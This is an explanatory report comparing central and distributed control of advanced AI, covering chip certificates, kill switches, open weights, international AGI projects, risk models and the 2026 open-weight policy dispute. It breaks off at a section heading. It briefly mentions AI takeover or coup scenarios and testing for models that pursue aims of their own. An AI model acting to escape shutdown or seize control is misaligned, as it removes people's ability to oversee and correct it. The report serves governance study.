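# Central and Distributed Control of Advanced AI: Whether a Mixture Is Stable and Where Its Boundary Lies

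## What does central or distributed control of advanced AI mean?

Control of advanced AI is central when one body, or a few acting together, can decide who may build, hold, use or stop an AI capability. It is distributed when many independent holders can each build, run or change a capability without anyone else's permission. In 2026, a few companies sell access to their strongest models but keep the models on machines they control, while other models, some nearly as strong, are free for anyone to download. This is a mixed arrangement, with some AI capabilities or functions under central control and others outside it.

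The models discussed here are large general-purpose systems that write text and computer code and carry out long tasks. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. To train a model, a developer uses specialised chips to process enormous quantities of data and adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good. The final values of these numbers are the model's weights. Compute is the processing power used to train and run the model. Anyone with the weights, the code to run them and enough compute has a working copy of the model.

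*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the complete weights, a description of the architecture and enough code to run it. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The framework, a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can reverse the release.

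### The layers of control

The question of who controls an AI model rarely has a single answer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control in general as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control is always held by someone at a particular level, so a person or group can lose it at one level and keep it at another. For AI, the levels that matter most are chips and data centres, the training run, the weights, users' access, and monitoring and shutdown.

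Chips are the most concentrated of these. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 worldwide (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). This gives the few suppliers, and the states where they are based, influence over who can train a frontier model. Hardware could extend that influence after the chips are sold. In one design that Belfield describes, a small processor on each chip needs a regularly renewed, cryptographically signed certificate from a remote party, and the chip slows down or stops without it.

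Training is harder to classify, partly because the terms are confusing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed training" for a run that one coordinator spreads over several data centres, and "decentralised training" for a run without a coordinator on computers that volunteers or customers contribute. Distributed training in this sense is therefore centrally controlled. New algorithms help both kinds by cutting the traffic between machines, often by a factor of 500. By mid-2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips scattered over several continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models did worse on tests than others of their size, and no training method had yet eliminated the coordinator entirely.

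At the next layer down, the weights can sit on one company's servers or on thousands of private disks. A company that keeps its weights can still choose how widely to sell access. It may serve the public or offer structured access, in which selected users work with a restricted model under set conditions. Monitoring and shutdown usually depend on who holds the weights. The provider of a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, Tse and colleagues write, the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or trace a misuse to its source.

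Kimi K3 shows how control can be central at some layers and distributed at others. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained the model centrally and announced it on 16 July 2026, then distributed possession by releasing the weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the American frontier. Moonshot kept some control over access, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. It alone also decides whether to publish the next version. Sharma argues that this control over future releases matters most, since countries that build on a free model come to depend on the next one. Malaysia's "sovereign AI" of 2025 gave the country a model's weights but much less control over the other layers. The model turned out to be from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to run on Huawei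 chips, and the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

For the largest models, downloadable weights currently change control over shutdown less than they change the other layers of control. Running such a model for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in big data centres that a government can find. Kryś and colleagues treat this as a remaining point of intervention. The argument is good for models that need these chips but weak for small ones that run on a desktop computer. It would weaken further if networks of private machines could share the work of running a large model.

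### Four forms of central control

A central body can hold its power in several ways, and proposals that sound alike often differ in which one they mean.

- Sole provision: only the centre does the thing. A central bank issues a country's banknotes and nobody else may. The AI equivalent would be a single project that carries out all frontier training.
- Permission: others may do it with a licence, as drivers do. Belfield suggests that regulators might come to approve particular training runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches.
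- Common standard: others do it freely so long as they follow shared rules. Any manufacturer can make an electrical plug, provided that it fits the socket and meets the safety code. Tests that every developer must run before releasing a model would work in this way.
- Stop power: the centre stays out of the activity but can halt it. A food-safety agency does not cook, and it can order a product off the shelves. The chip that needs a renewed certificate is a stop power over compute.

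Real systems combine these forms of control. An airline needs a licence, follows common rules and must ground its planes when the aviation authority orders it to. An authority that grants permission has to decide in advance, when there may be little evidence about what a model can do. An authority that can order a model stopped can wait for evidence, but its order has to reach someone able to carry it out. A provider can switch off a closed model, whereas an order to halt an open-weight one has to go to everyone who runs a copy, or to whoever supplies their computing.

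### Who decides and who carries out

A central authority can direct work that happens in many places. Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to reach them, and with AI either can be concentrated while the other is spread out. Kryś and colleagues similarly sort training runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of sites.

| | Computing at one site | Computing at many sites |
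|---|---|---|
| One party in charge | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties contribute | Hypothetical | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a more elaborate combination of central authority and distributed execution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means in this note AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, making it a sole provider, and the project would hire private companies to do the development. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The weights would be encrypted and split into fragments, one for each founder,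 and reassembling them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Distributing control in this way is meant to stop the United States, which would hold 52% of the votes, from seizing the whole project. The aim is a central project without a single point of failure, meaning a component whose breakdown, capture or misuse brings down everything that depends on it.

Belfield describes "multiparty control" of chips, under which a large training run starts only after every party has approved it cryptographically. Arrangements like this are close to the opposite of distributed control, though they can look like it, because each party can stop the others from acting. Under distributed control, each holder can act without the others' approval.

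The same terms are also used for a separate question, whether one institution should regulate AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use "centralisation" for the degree to which a single body, usually a global one, coordinates and oversees a set of AI issues. World trade is close to centralised in this sense under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is split among many bodies, which has caused problems. For example, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged the use of substitute chemicals that were potent greenhouse gases, and it took until the 2010s to settle the conflict with climate policy. But Cihon and colleagues also argue that a central institution is slow to set up and brittle afterwards, and they conclude that much depends on its design. None of this settles who should hold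 AI capabilities, because a single world regulator could let anyone download any model, and a patchwork of national regulators, which is roughly what exists now, is compatible with only a handful of firms being able to reach the frontier.

### Who the centre can be

The centre may be a company, a state, an alliance of states or an international body. A state's involvement can vary widely, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a single project under direct government control as the extreme end of the range.

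Belfield ranks three candidates for building the most advanced systems on seven properties. The candidates are private companies, one national government, and an American-led alliance working with companies. Companies rank last on legitimacy, security against theft, and safety, because competition pushes them to hurry and they would not bear all the harm from an accident. They are the most feasible because their projects already exist. A national project is the most secure, but it ranks worst on the risk that its owner will misuse it, on rivalry, and on peace, because other states would have reason to fear it. The alliance ranks first on five of the seven properties, second on security, and last on feasibility.

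These rankings are one scholar's judgements, and some are open to doubt. Belfield ranks the alliance best for avoiding rivalry, but its design excludes China, and a companion proposal would deny advanced chips to countries that stay outside an inspection regime. A reader in Beijing might well rank it differently. Forethought concedes part of this point when it compares a coalition of democracies with a UN project. It says the UN project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but would be harder to set up and could be deadlocked in the Security Council.

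The choice matters because the dangers of the same power depend on who holds it. A company with a stop switch could use it against a competitor, and a government could use it against an opposition party or a neighbouring country. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls the overall balance very unclear but tentatively opposes merging Western efforts, because a merger would concentrate power. Forethought's note on an international project leans towards a monopoly, provided no single country controls it. The two positions are compatible only if the voting rules and kill switches would work under pressure, which no one has been able to test.

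### The present mixture

Business spending on AI in 2026 is highly concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business AI, reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Open-weight models account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, partly because they are cheaper. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and closed ones about $0.70, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper account of the same report. Chinese models account for 89% of American firms' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi family alone accounts for 61%, and Llama, from the American company Meta, for 7%. The leading laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models over which outsiders have very little say.

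Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and other counts rank the top companies differently. *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, in The Decoder, reports an older survey by a16z, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, that gave OpenAI about 56% of spending on models. Counting customers instead of money narrows the gaps. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) used spending records from American businesses that are clients of the finance company Ramp, and found that 44.8% paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. A survey of about 500 firms in SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* found that 40% used Google's Gemini in March 2026, far above Google's share of spending in Menlo's figures. The measures diverge so much because a few customers do most of the spending. In Kharazian's data, 1% of businesses supply 80%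 of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. All of these counts still show a market concentrated in a few AI companies, though the figures are mostly about American firms.

Usage is less lopsided on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports that in the week to 1 November 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the 27th week running. Even these figures overstate how far control has spread, because a developer who rents Kimi from a hosting company uses an open-weight model but holds no copy, and can lose the service like any other customer. Open weights do give the developer the option of moving to another host or running the model in-house.

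### Stability

A mixed arrangement is stable if incentives, technical change and ordinary shocks (such as a theft, a change of government or a fall in the market) do not push it to full centralisation or full dispersal. The boundary can still move, since capabilities could pass from closed to open models every year and the arrangement would remain mixed as long as new closed capabilities replaced them. A bad division of control can also be stable and could last for decades.

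A mixture can fail through leakage outward, in which restricted capabilities reach everyone faster than the centre can replace them or the world can prepare. Someone may steal or publish the weights. A rival may work out the same methods, or use distillation, which copies much of a model's ability at lower cost by training another model on its outputs. The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in models that anyone can hold. How useful a restriction is depends on the length of this lag.

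The opposite failure is absorption, in which the centre takes over what the rules had left free. Governments can do this by law, and in 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both reportedly considering limits on open-weight models. Companies can also cause it if they stop publishing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI pulls so far ahead that it becomes a world government in practice. The centre cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it would have to control future releases and the chips that run the old ones.

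Each failure can also make the other more likely. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help. A government that provides this security gains influence over the company, so preventing leaks can become the first step towards the government absorbing it.

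## What are the cases for central control, for distributed control and for a mixture?

### The vulnerable world

The best-known case for central control starts from the number of people who could misuse a technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people some do, and in Bostrom's world they could. Physicists could not keep the method secret for long, and no government could remove glass and metal from the economy.

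Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, as he defines it, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

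A technology harder to use than the glass bomb could still make the world vulnerable, because the more damage a single attack does, the fewer people need to be capable of one. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same group could spend that year making a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

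He sees two general remedies: policing good enough to stop practically any individual, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. The policing could go as far as a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI software would watch the feed and alert officers to anything suspicious. For biology he also suggests a milder measure, which is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Closed AI models already work in much the same way.

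One limit of this case for central control of AI is that concentration has to be drastic to help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from such technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers a disaster would take. By the same reasoning, halving the number of holders of a dangerous AI capability would reduce the risk only a little, while cutting it from millions to a dozen could reduce the risk a great deal.

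A weapon can also be dangerous when only a few actors hold it. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, only a few states have the weapon, but whoever attacks first survives, so each has a reason to attack before the others do. Tighter control inside each country would not remove that incentive and might make wars worse. Bostrom therefore wants global governance as well as policing, and he admits that this creates a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime could forbid every experiment with an alternative, which might end political progress. He does not decide whether the protection is worth that risk. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns of the harms of relying too heavily on governance.

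### Counting the holders

A simple model illustrates Bostrom's point about numbers. Suppose each of n independent holders has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the yearly risk is 3.9% with four holders and 63.4% with a hundred.

Now suppose that a single holder has the capability, with a yearly chance q of abusing its power or losing control of the capability. Central control is safer if q is below 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the two arrangements are equally risky when n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p). With p at 1% and q at 10%, this crossing point is about 10.5, so ten independent holders are slightly safer than a single holder and eleven are slightly more dangerous. If q is 50%, the crossing point rises to about 69.

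| Independent holders | Yearly risk if each has a 1% chance | Yearly risk if the other holders stop 90% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 69 | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

If the centre were no more dangerous than an ordinary holder (q = p), one holder would always be safer than several. Anyone who argues that distribution is safer therefore has to show either that the centre is more dangerous than an ordinary holder or that the holders protect one another. Both are plausible. A sole holder has more power to abuse and is a more attractive target for thieves and plotters.

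In this model, public release is much riskier than competition among a few companies. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. If each person who downloaded a sufficiently dangerous model had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of using it that way, the chance that at least one of them would do so within a year would pass 50% at about 693,000 downloads. This applies only to capabilities that let one person cause a disaster. For most of what AI models do, each holder's chance of causing one is zero or close to it, so the number of holders hardly matters.

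The assumption of independence is often false. A hundred firms running copies of one model share its flaws, and in the extreme case they all fail together or not at all. The chance of a disaster then stays at 1% however many firms there are, but the disaster is a hundred failures at once. Holders also defend against each other. For a hundred holders to be as safe as four, they would have to block 96% of the attacks any of them attempted. That might be possible in computer security, where the defender can fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, but it is harder to imagine for a pathogen.

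The value of p also depends on n, because competitors may hurry more and take less care when there are more of them. The model treats all disasters as equally bad. If abuse by the centre would do ten times the harm of a disaster caused by one of a hundred holders, for example because it led to a permanent dictatorship, the break-even value of q falls from 63.4% to 6.3%. Nobody has measured p or q for advanced AI, so the model cannot be used to determine which arrangement is safer. People may disagree about central control only because they assume different values of q.

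### Defence without a centre

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for building technology that makes q matter less. The abbreviation stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to choose ones that do not require giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other, because free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people fight until the strongest takes over, or they accept a permanent protector.

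His examples are mostly physical. In a story set in 2042, a new virus reaches a city where buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus from a single breath, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. Sixty per cent of people follow simple advice on masks and staying at home, and the outbreak dies away within two months without anyone having to lock the city down or decide who may study viruses.

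Buterin uses Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of the safety he does not want. He objects that the centre is often the source of the danger. He points to the Covid pandemic, which may have begun with virus research that several governments funded, and to the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. With AI, he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. These examples show that q is not zero, but they are little help in estimating its size. Badly supervised research is also a reason for stricter control of laboratories, which is a central function.

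Bostrom and Buterin reach different conclusions from a similar principle. Bostrom had already proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin's d/acc adds the requirement that the protection be decentralised. They disagree about what happens if the protection arrives too late or never arrives. Bostrom warns that in some fields attackers may keep the advantage even when technology is fully mature, so better defences would not be enough there.

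The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety who expected AGI within about three years and AI far beyond human ability within another three. A society cannot refit its buildings and rewrite its software that fast. His first answer is legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI, and perhaps also for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give everyone a reason to secure their machines. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need a renewable certificate like the one Belfield describes, signed each week by three major international bodies. The signatures would cover every such chip or none, so no government could secretly exempt its military.

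Although Buterin is the leading advocate of decentralised defence, this measure would create a central emergency power to stop industrial AI. All three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could halt it everywhere by refusing. Buterin limits the danger by exempting consumer computers, and he describes the measure as a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

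### One Western project or several

In December 2024, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought compared a single Western project to build AGI with several competing ones. They expected the number of projects to affect racing, the concentration of power, and the security of the models.

A merger would remove the race between Western companies, but Davidson and Hadshar think the gain might be small, because regulation could also slow that race and competitors sometimes push each other to be safer, for instance by scrutinising one another's systems. It is unclear whether a merger would ease or intensify the race with China. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its chips, which would give it room to slow down at the critical moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, a large state project could become bureaucratic, and a government that had justified the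 merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

A single project would be easier to secure in some ways, because there would be fewer systems to protect and more government help in protecting them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so thieves might try to steal from it earlier and put more effort into it. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep the model weights from minor groups than from China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive to steal them. The security argument for merging is therefore much stronger for someone who mainly fears terrorists misusing AI than for someone who mainly fears a rival state.

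The effect on power is the clearest of the three. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, the public would get worse access to advanced AI because no competitor would be trying to sell it to them, and the project would be closer to the government. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and its charter could forbid political lobbying, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. A company that competes has to sell good services to survive, whereas a monopoly that shares its technology voluntarily could stop. They tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because concentrated power would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely.

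They also list ways they could be wrong. Good enough security may be possible for one project but not for several. Regulators may fail to restrain competing companies, or China may be unable to speed up in response to a merger. Someone may design a project that actually shares its technology and resists a coup. They may also have weighed the different dangers wrongly. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10% and accept that a higher figure could reverse their conclusion.

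The case for a merger also depends heavily on how concentrated power would be without one. Two companies already receive 86% of the business spending that Menlo Ventures measured. Merging two leading companies would concentrate power less than merging ten, although even two rivals can expose each other and compete for customers. The calculation in the previous section gives little reason to merge so few holders unless the merged holder would be much safer than those it replaced.

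### Distributed checks and central anchors

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reject the choice between central and distributed control. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth holder of power in society, beside the people, the state and business, because AI now sorts job applicants, ranks news and decides on loans at such a scale that everyone else has to adapt to it. They do not mean that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. They see the task as stopping any of the four from dominating the rest.

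Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues take the American constitution as their model. Thomas Jefferson wanted power spread out to protect liberty, Alexander Hamilton wanted a strong centre to hold the country together, and James Madison's design included both. For AI, they propose distributed checks. Local communities could refuse an AI system, open-source, public and private developers would compete, humans could override high-stakes decisions, and an AI system's authority to decide would expire unless somebody renewed it. They combine these checks with central "anchors of stability". These include an independent oversight body that can compel evidence, a list of decisions that no AI may make (criminal sentences, for example), a duty on those who deploy AI to act in the interests of the people it affects, and publicly owned AI infrastructure.

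They defend combining central and distributed control by describing how each fails alone. Distributed systems cope badly with shocks that hit everyone, and competition can drive standards down. Heavily centralised systems have single points of failure, and a central authority that makes a mistake can lose its legitimacy. A good arrangement would score well on both "aspiration", meaning room to experiment and flourish, and "stability", meaning the ability to absorb shocks without collapse. They suggest possible indicators, such as market concentration and the rate at which people found companies, but they set no values at which power should become more or less centralised.

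Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mostly plan for governing the use of AI. The largest gap for AI policy is that they say little about who may possess a dangerous model. They count open-source development as one of the healthy distributed checks and do not set a level of danger above which it should stop. They also expect authority to move back and forth as conditions change, with temporary centralisation when AI advances quickly and creates risks for the whole system. Authority over a model cannot move back in this way once its weights are openly released, because the release is permanent. Centralisation may be hard to reverse too, since by their own account governments that take emergency powers over AI may keep them after the emergency ends.

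The constitutional comparison is still useful because it shows that a mixture can be designed and need not be a halfway compromise. It also shows how much institutional support a mixture needs. The plan relies on courts, elections and competitive markets, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave authoritarian states for separate study. They warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and nobody decides anything. They want a small central authority with real power and local bodies that can act quickly.

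### Futures with one developer or many

Two scenario studies from 2025 use centralisation to sort possible futures. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, presents eight scenarios that combine two patterns of development with four outcomes. The team drafted the scenarios after a literature review and revised them after 26 interviews with specialists in AI and geopolitics.

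| Outcome | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of what happens. The grid cannot show this, because they designed it to have a scenario for every outcome in both columns. It does show that neither pattern rules out a good or a bad result for the United States. They also judge outcomes from the US point of view, so a future that went well for most countries but badly for the United States would count as a loss.

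*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also varies the speed of progress across five scenarios, each with two endings. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", an American company publishes the weights of a powerful AI agent with safeguards against malicious retraining. Independent researchers break the safeguards within months, and criminals use the altered model to attack small firms and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and closed providers sell protection to the victims. Keeping AI closed also goes wrong in the scenario "Big AI", where a deepfake crisis leads the United States to restrict open models and one ending leaves a few firms too powerful for even governments to challenge.

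"Decentralised mayhem" and a happier scenario, "A bright winter", share the same history up to the middle of 2027. Open models are widespread in both, but one company's huge training run succeeds in the first and disappoints in the second. This suggests that whether open weights are safe depends on what the models can do, which fits the model of n holders, where the outcome depends on p. Both scenarios also assume that AI progress slows by late 2026, which did not happen.

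These scenarios are not evidence of how likely any future is. Pavel and colleagues say they chose theirs for the size of their impact rather than their probability, and CFG chose its own partly to provoke thought. A vivid story can make an outcome feel probable even when there is no evidence for it. The studies are more useful for testing whether a policy would still make sense if the world turned out differently.

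### The dispute of July 2026

The argument moved from theory to policy in July 2026, when reports suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, three days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, technology companies issued an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply within days.

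The two sides agree on the immediate question of whether to ban open-weight models. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little for security, because the ban would be unlikely to cover terrorists or hostile states. The signatories' economic case is that open weights let universities, start-ups and public bodies use advanced AI without training it themselves, put pressure on prices, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. Amodei agrees about access and customer control, and about competition "at least for some use cases".

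The signatories and Amodei differ on distillation more in emphasis than in principle. The signatories defend it as an ordinary way to improve models, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions. Amodei favours targeted measures too, but he is much more worried about copying on an industrial scale, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. He would also tighten controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

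The main disagreement is about safety. The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights they release, but argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also argue that a wide community of researchers will find flaws and develop safeguards. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers would gain the advantage. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

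Both sides offer thin evidence. The signatories rely on the history of open-source software, where public code has often proved secure because many people inspect and repair it. That record is relevant to cyberattacks but much less so to a pandemic, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight and nobody can do that for human bodies. Amodei's example is strong for biology, but he gives no comparable argument for cyberattacks, where the signatories' case is strongest. A single answer for all open models therefore seems unlikely to be right.

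The signatories also argue that closed models are not safe by default, because outsiders cannot see how they fail, thieves can breach them, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Amodei does not answer the argument about single points of failure, though it is the one that a reader of d/acc and *The Digital Gorilla* would press. Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests do not show who is right. Several signatories sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, and Anthropic earns its money from closed ones.

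Amodei's main proposal on misuse is mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology and for signs that the model might pursue aims of its own. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The signatories also support testing, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. That rule is reasonable for an ordinary product, which a regulator can withdraw after the first injuries, but an open-weight model stays in circulation after the harm appears.

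Amodei does not say what should happen when an open model fails its test. If the developer could not then publish the weights, the test would work as a permission, and failing it would in effect ban the open release of that model. If the developer only had to publish the results, the test would be a common standard that could not stop a release. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks this is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. A test of the model alone can measure how much it would help an attacker, but not how well hospitals, software companies and governments would use it to defend themselves.

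## What makes a function need central control?

Arguments about AI as a whole tend to depend on guesses about who is most dangerous. Economists and researchers who study industrial accidents have long worked on the narrower question of what makes a particular job, such as eradicating a disease or running a railway, suit a central authority. Their answers depend on how people's efforts combine, how far the effects reach, who has the necessary knowledge and how quickly problems spread.

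### How efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that a group's protection, usually assumed to depend on the sum of its members' contributions, can instead depend on the smallest or the largest contribution. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, explains the three cases with a walled city. If everyone works on a single wall, its strength depends on their total effort. If the wall varies in height, attackers will climb the lowest stretch. If there are several walls, the city's protection depends on the highest one.

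*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary on climate policy in *Resources*, gives modern examples. The climate responds to the sum of all countries' emissions, while a single well-funded mission could deflect an asteroid. Smallpox eradication had to succeed everywhere. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts, the disease might still be spreading.

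Suppose five companies or countries have protection levels of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 3. The group's protection is 35 if it is the sum of these levels, 3 if it depends only on the lowest and 9 if it depends only on the highest.

| | Efforts add up | Weakest effort decides | Best effort decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35 | 3 | 9 |
| The weakest actor gains 4 points | 39 | 7 | 9 |
| The strongest actor gains 4 points | 39 | 3 | 13 |
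| The weakest actor has to leave | 32 | 7 | 9 |

When efforts add up, it does not matter who supplies the extra points. A centre can pay for more protection or fine actors that provide too little, and it is unlikely to need more control than a common standard for each actor's share. When the weakest effort determines the result, the other four actors cannot make up for it however much they spend. The natural remedy is a common standard that everyone must meet, backed by a licence requirement or the power to stop an actor that falls short. Excluding the weakest actor does as much good here as raising its effort to 7.

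When the best effort decides, 26 of the 35 points achieve nothing, which favours funding one project well and letting everyone use its results, provided someone knows in advance which project will work. If nobody knows, there is a case for funding several. Three independent teams that each have a 50% chance of success have an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds, and a single team would have to be much better than any of them to match that. Compulsion may also be unnecessary, since one rich country would pay to deflect an asteroid by itself. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) think great powers might likewise supply some AI safety for their own sake. But they add that safety research often improves capabilities too, so a state that finds a better method may keep it secret.

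Varian models self-interested actors. Let P(x) be the probability that a system works at protection level x, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the one before. An actor who values success at 1 and pays c per unit stops when the gain from another unit, P′(x), has fallen to c. When the weakest effort sets the level of protection for everyone, nobody benefits from doing more than the actor with the highest cost, so the group reaches, at best, the level where P′(x) equals the highest c. The best level for the group is where P′(x) equals the average c, which means more protection if costs differ and the same amount if they are equal. Weakest-link problems therefore call for compulsion mainly when the actors' costs differ, whereas actors with similar costs may only need a way to agree on a level. A larger group is also more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive.

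If careless actors must pay for all the damage they cause, their victims have no reason to protect themselves, which is a serious problem when everyone's effort is needed. Varian shows that a negligence rule solves this by making people pay only if they fall below a set level of care. Somebody has to set that level, so even a system of private lawsuits relies on a common standard.

Laboratory experiments mostly fit the theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found, as predicted, that people free-ride least when the weakest contribution determines the outcome and most when the best one does. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, did not tell participants exactly how much protection was enough. This uncertainty did the most damage in weakest-link groups, where the others could not make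 up for one low contribution. AI developers face the same uncertainty, since nobody knows how much protection a frontier model needs.

### Local needs and wider effects

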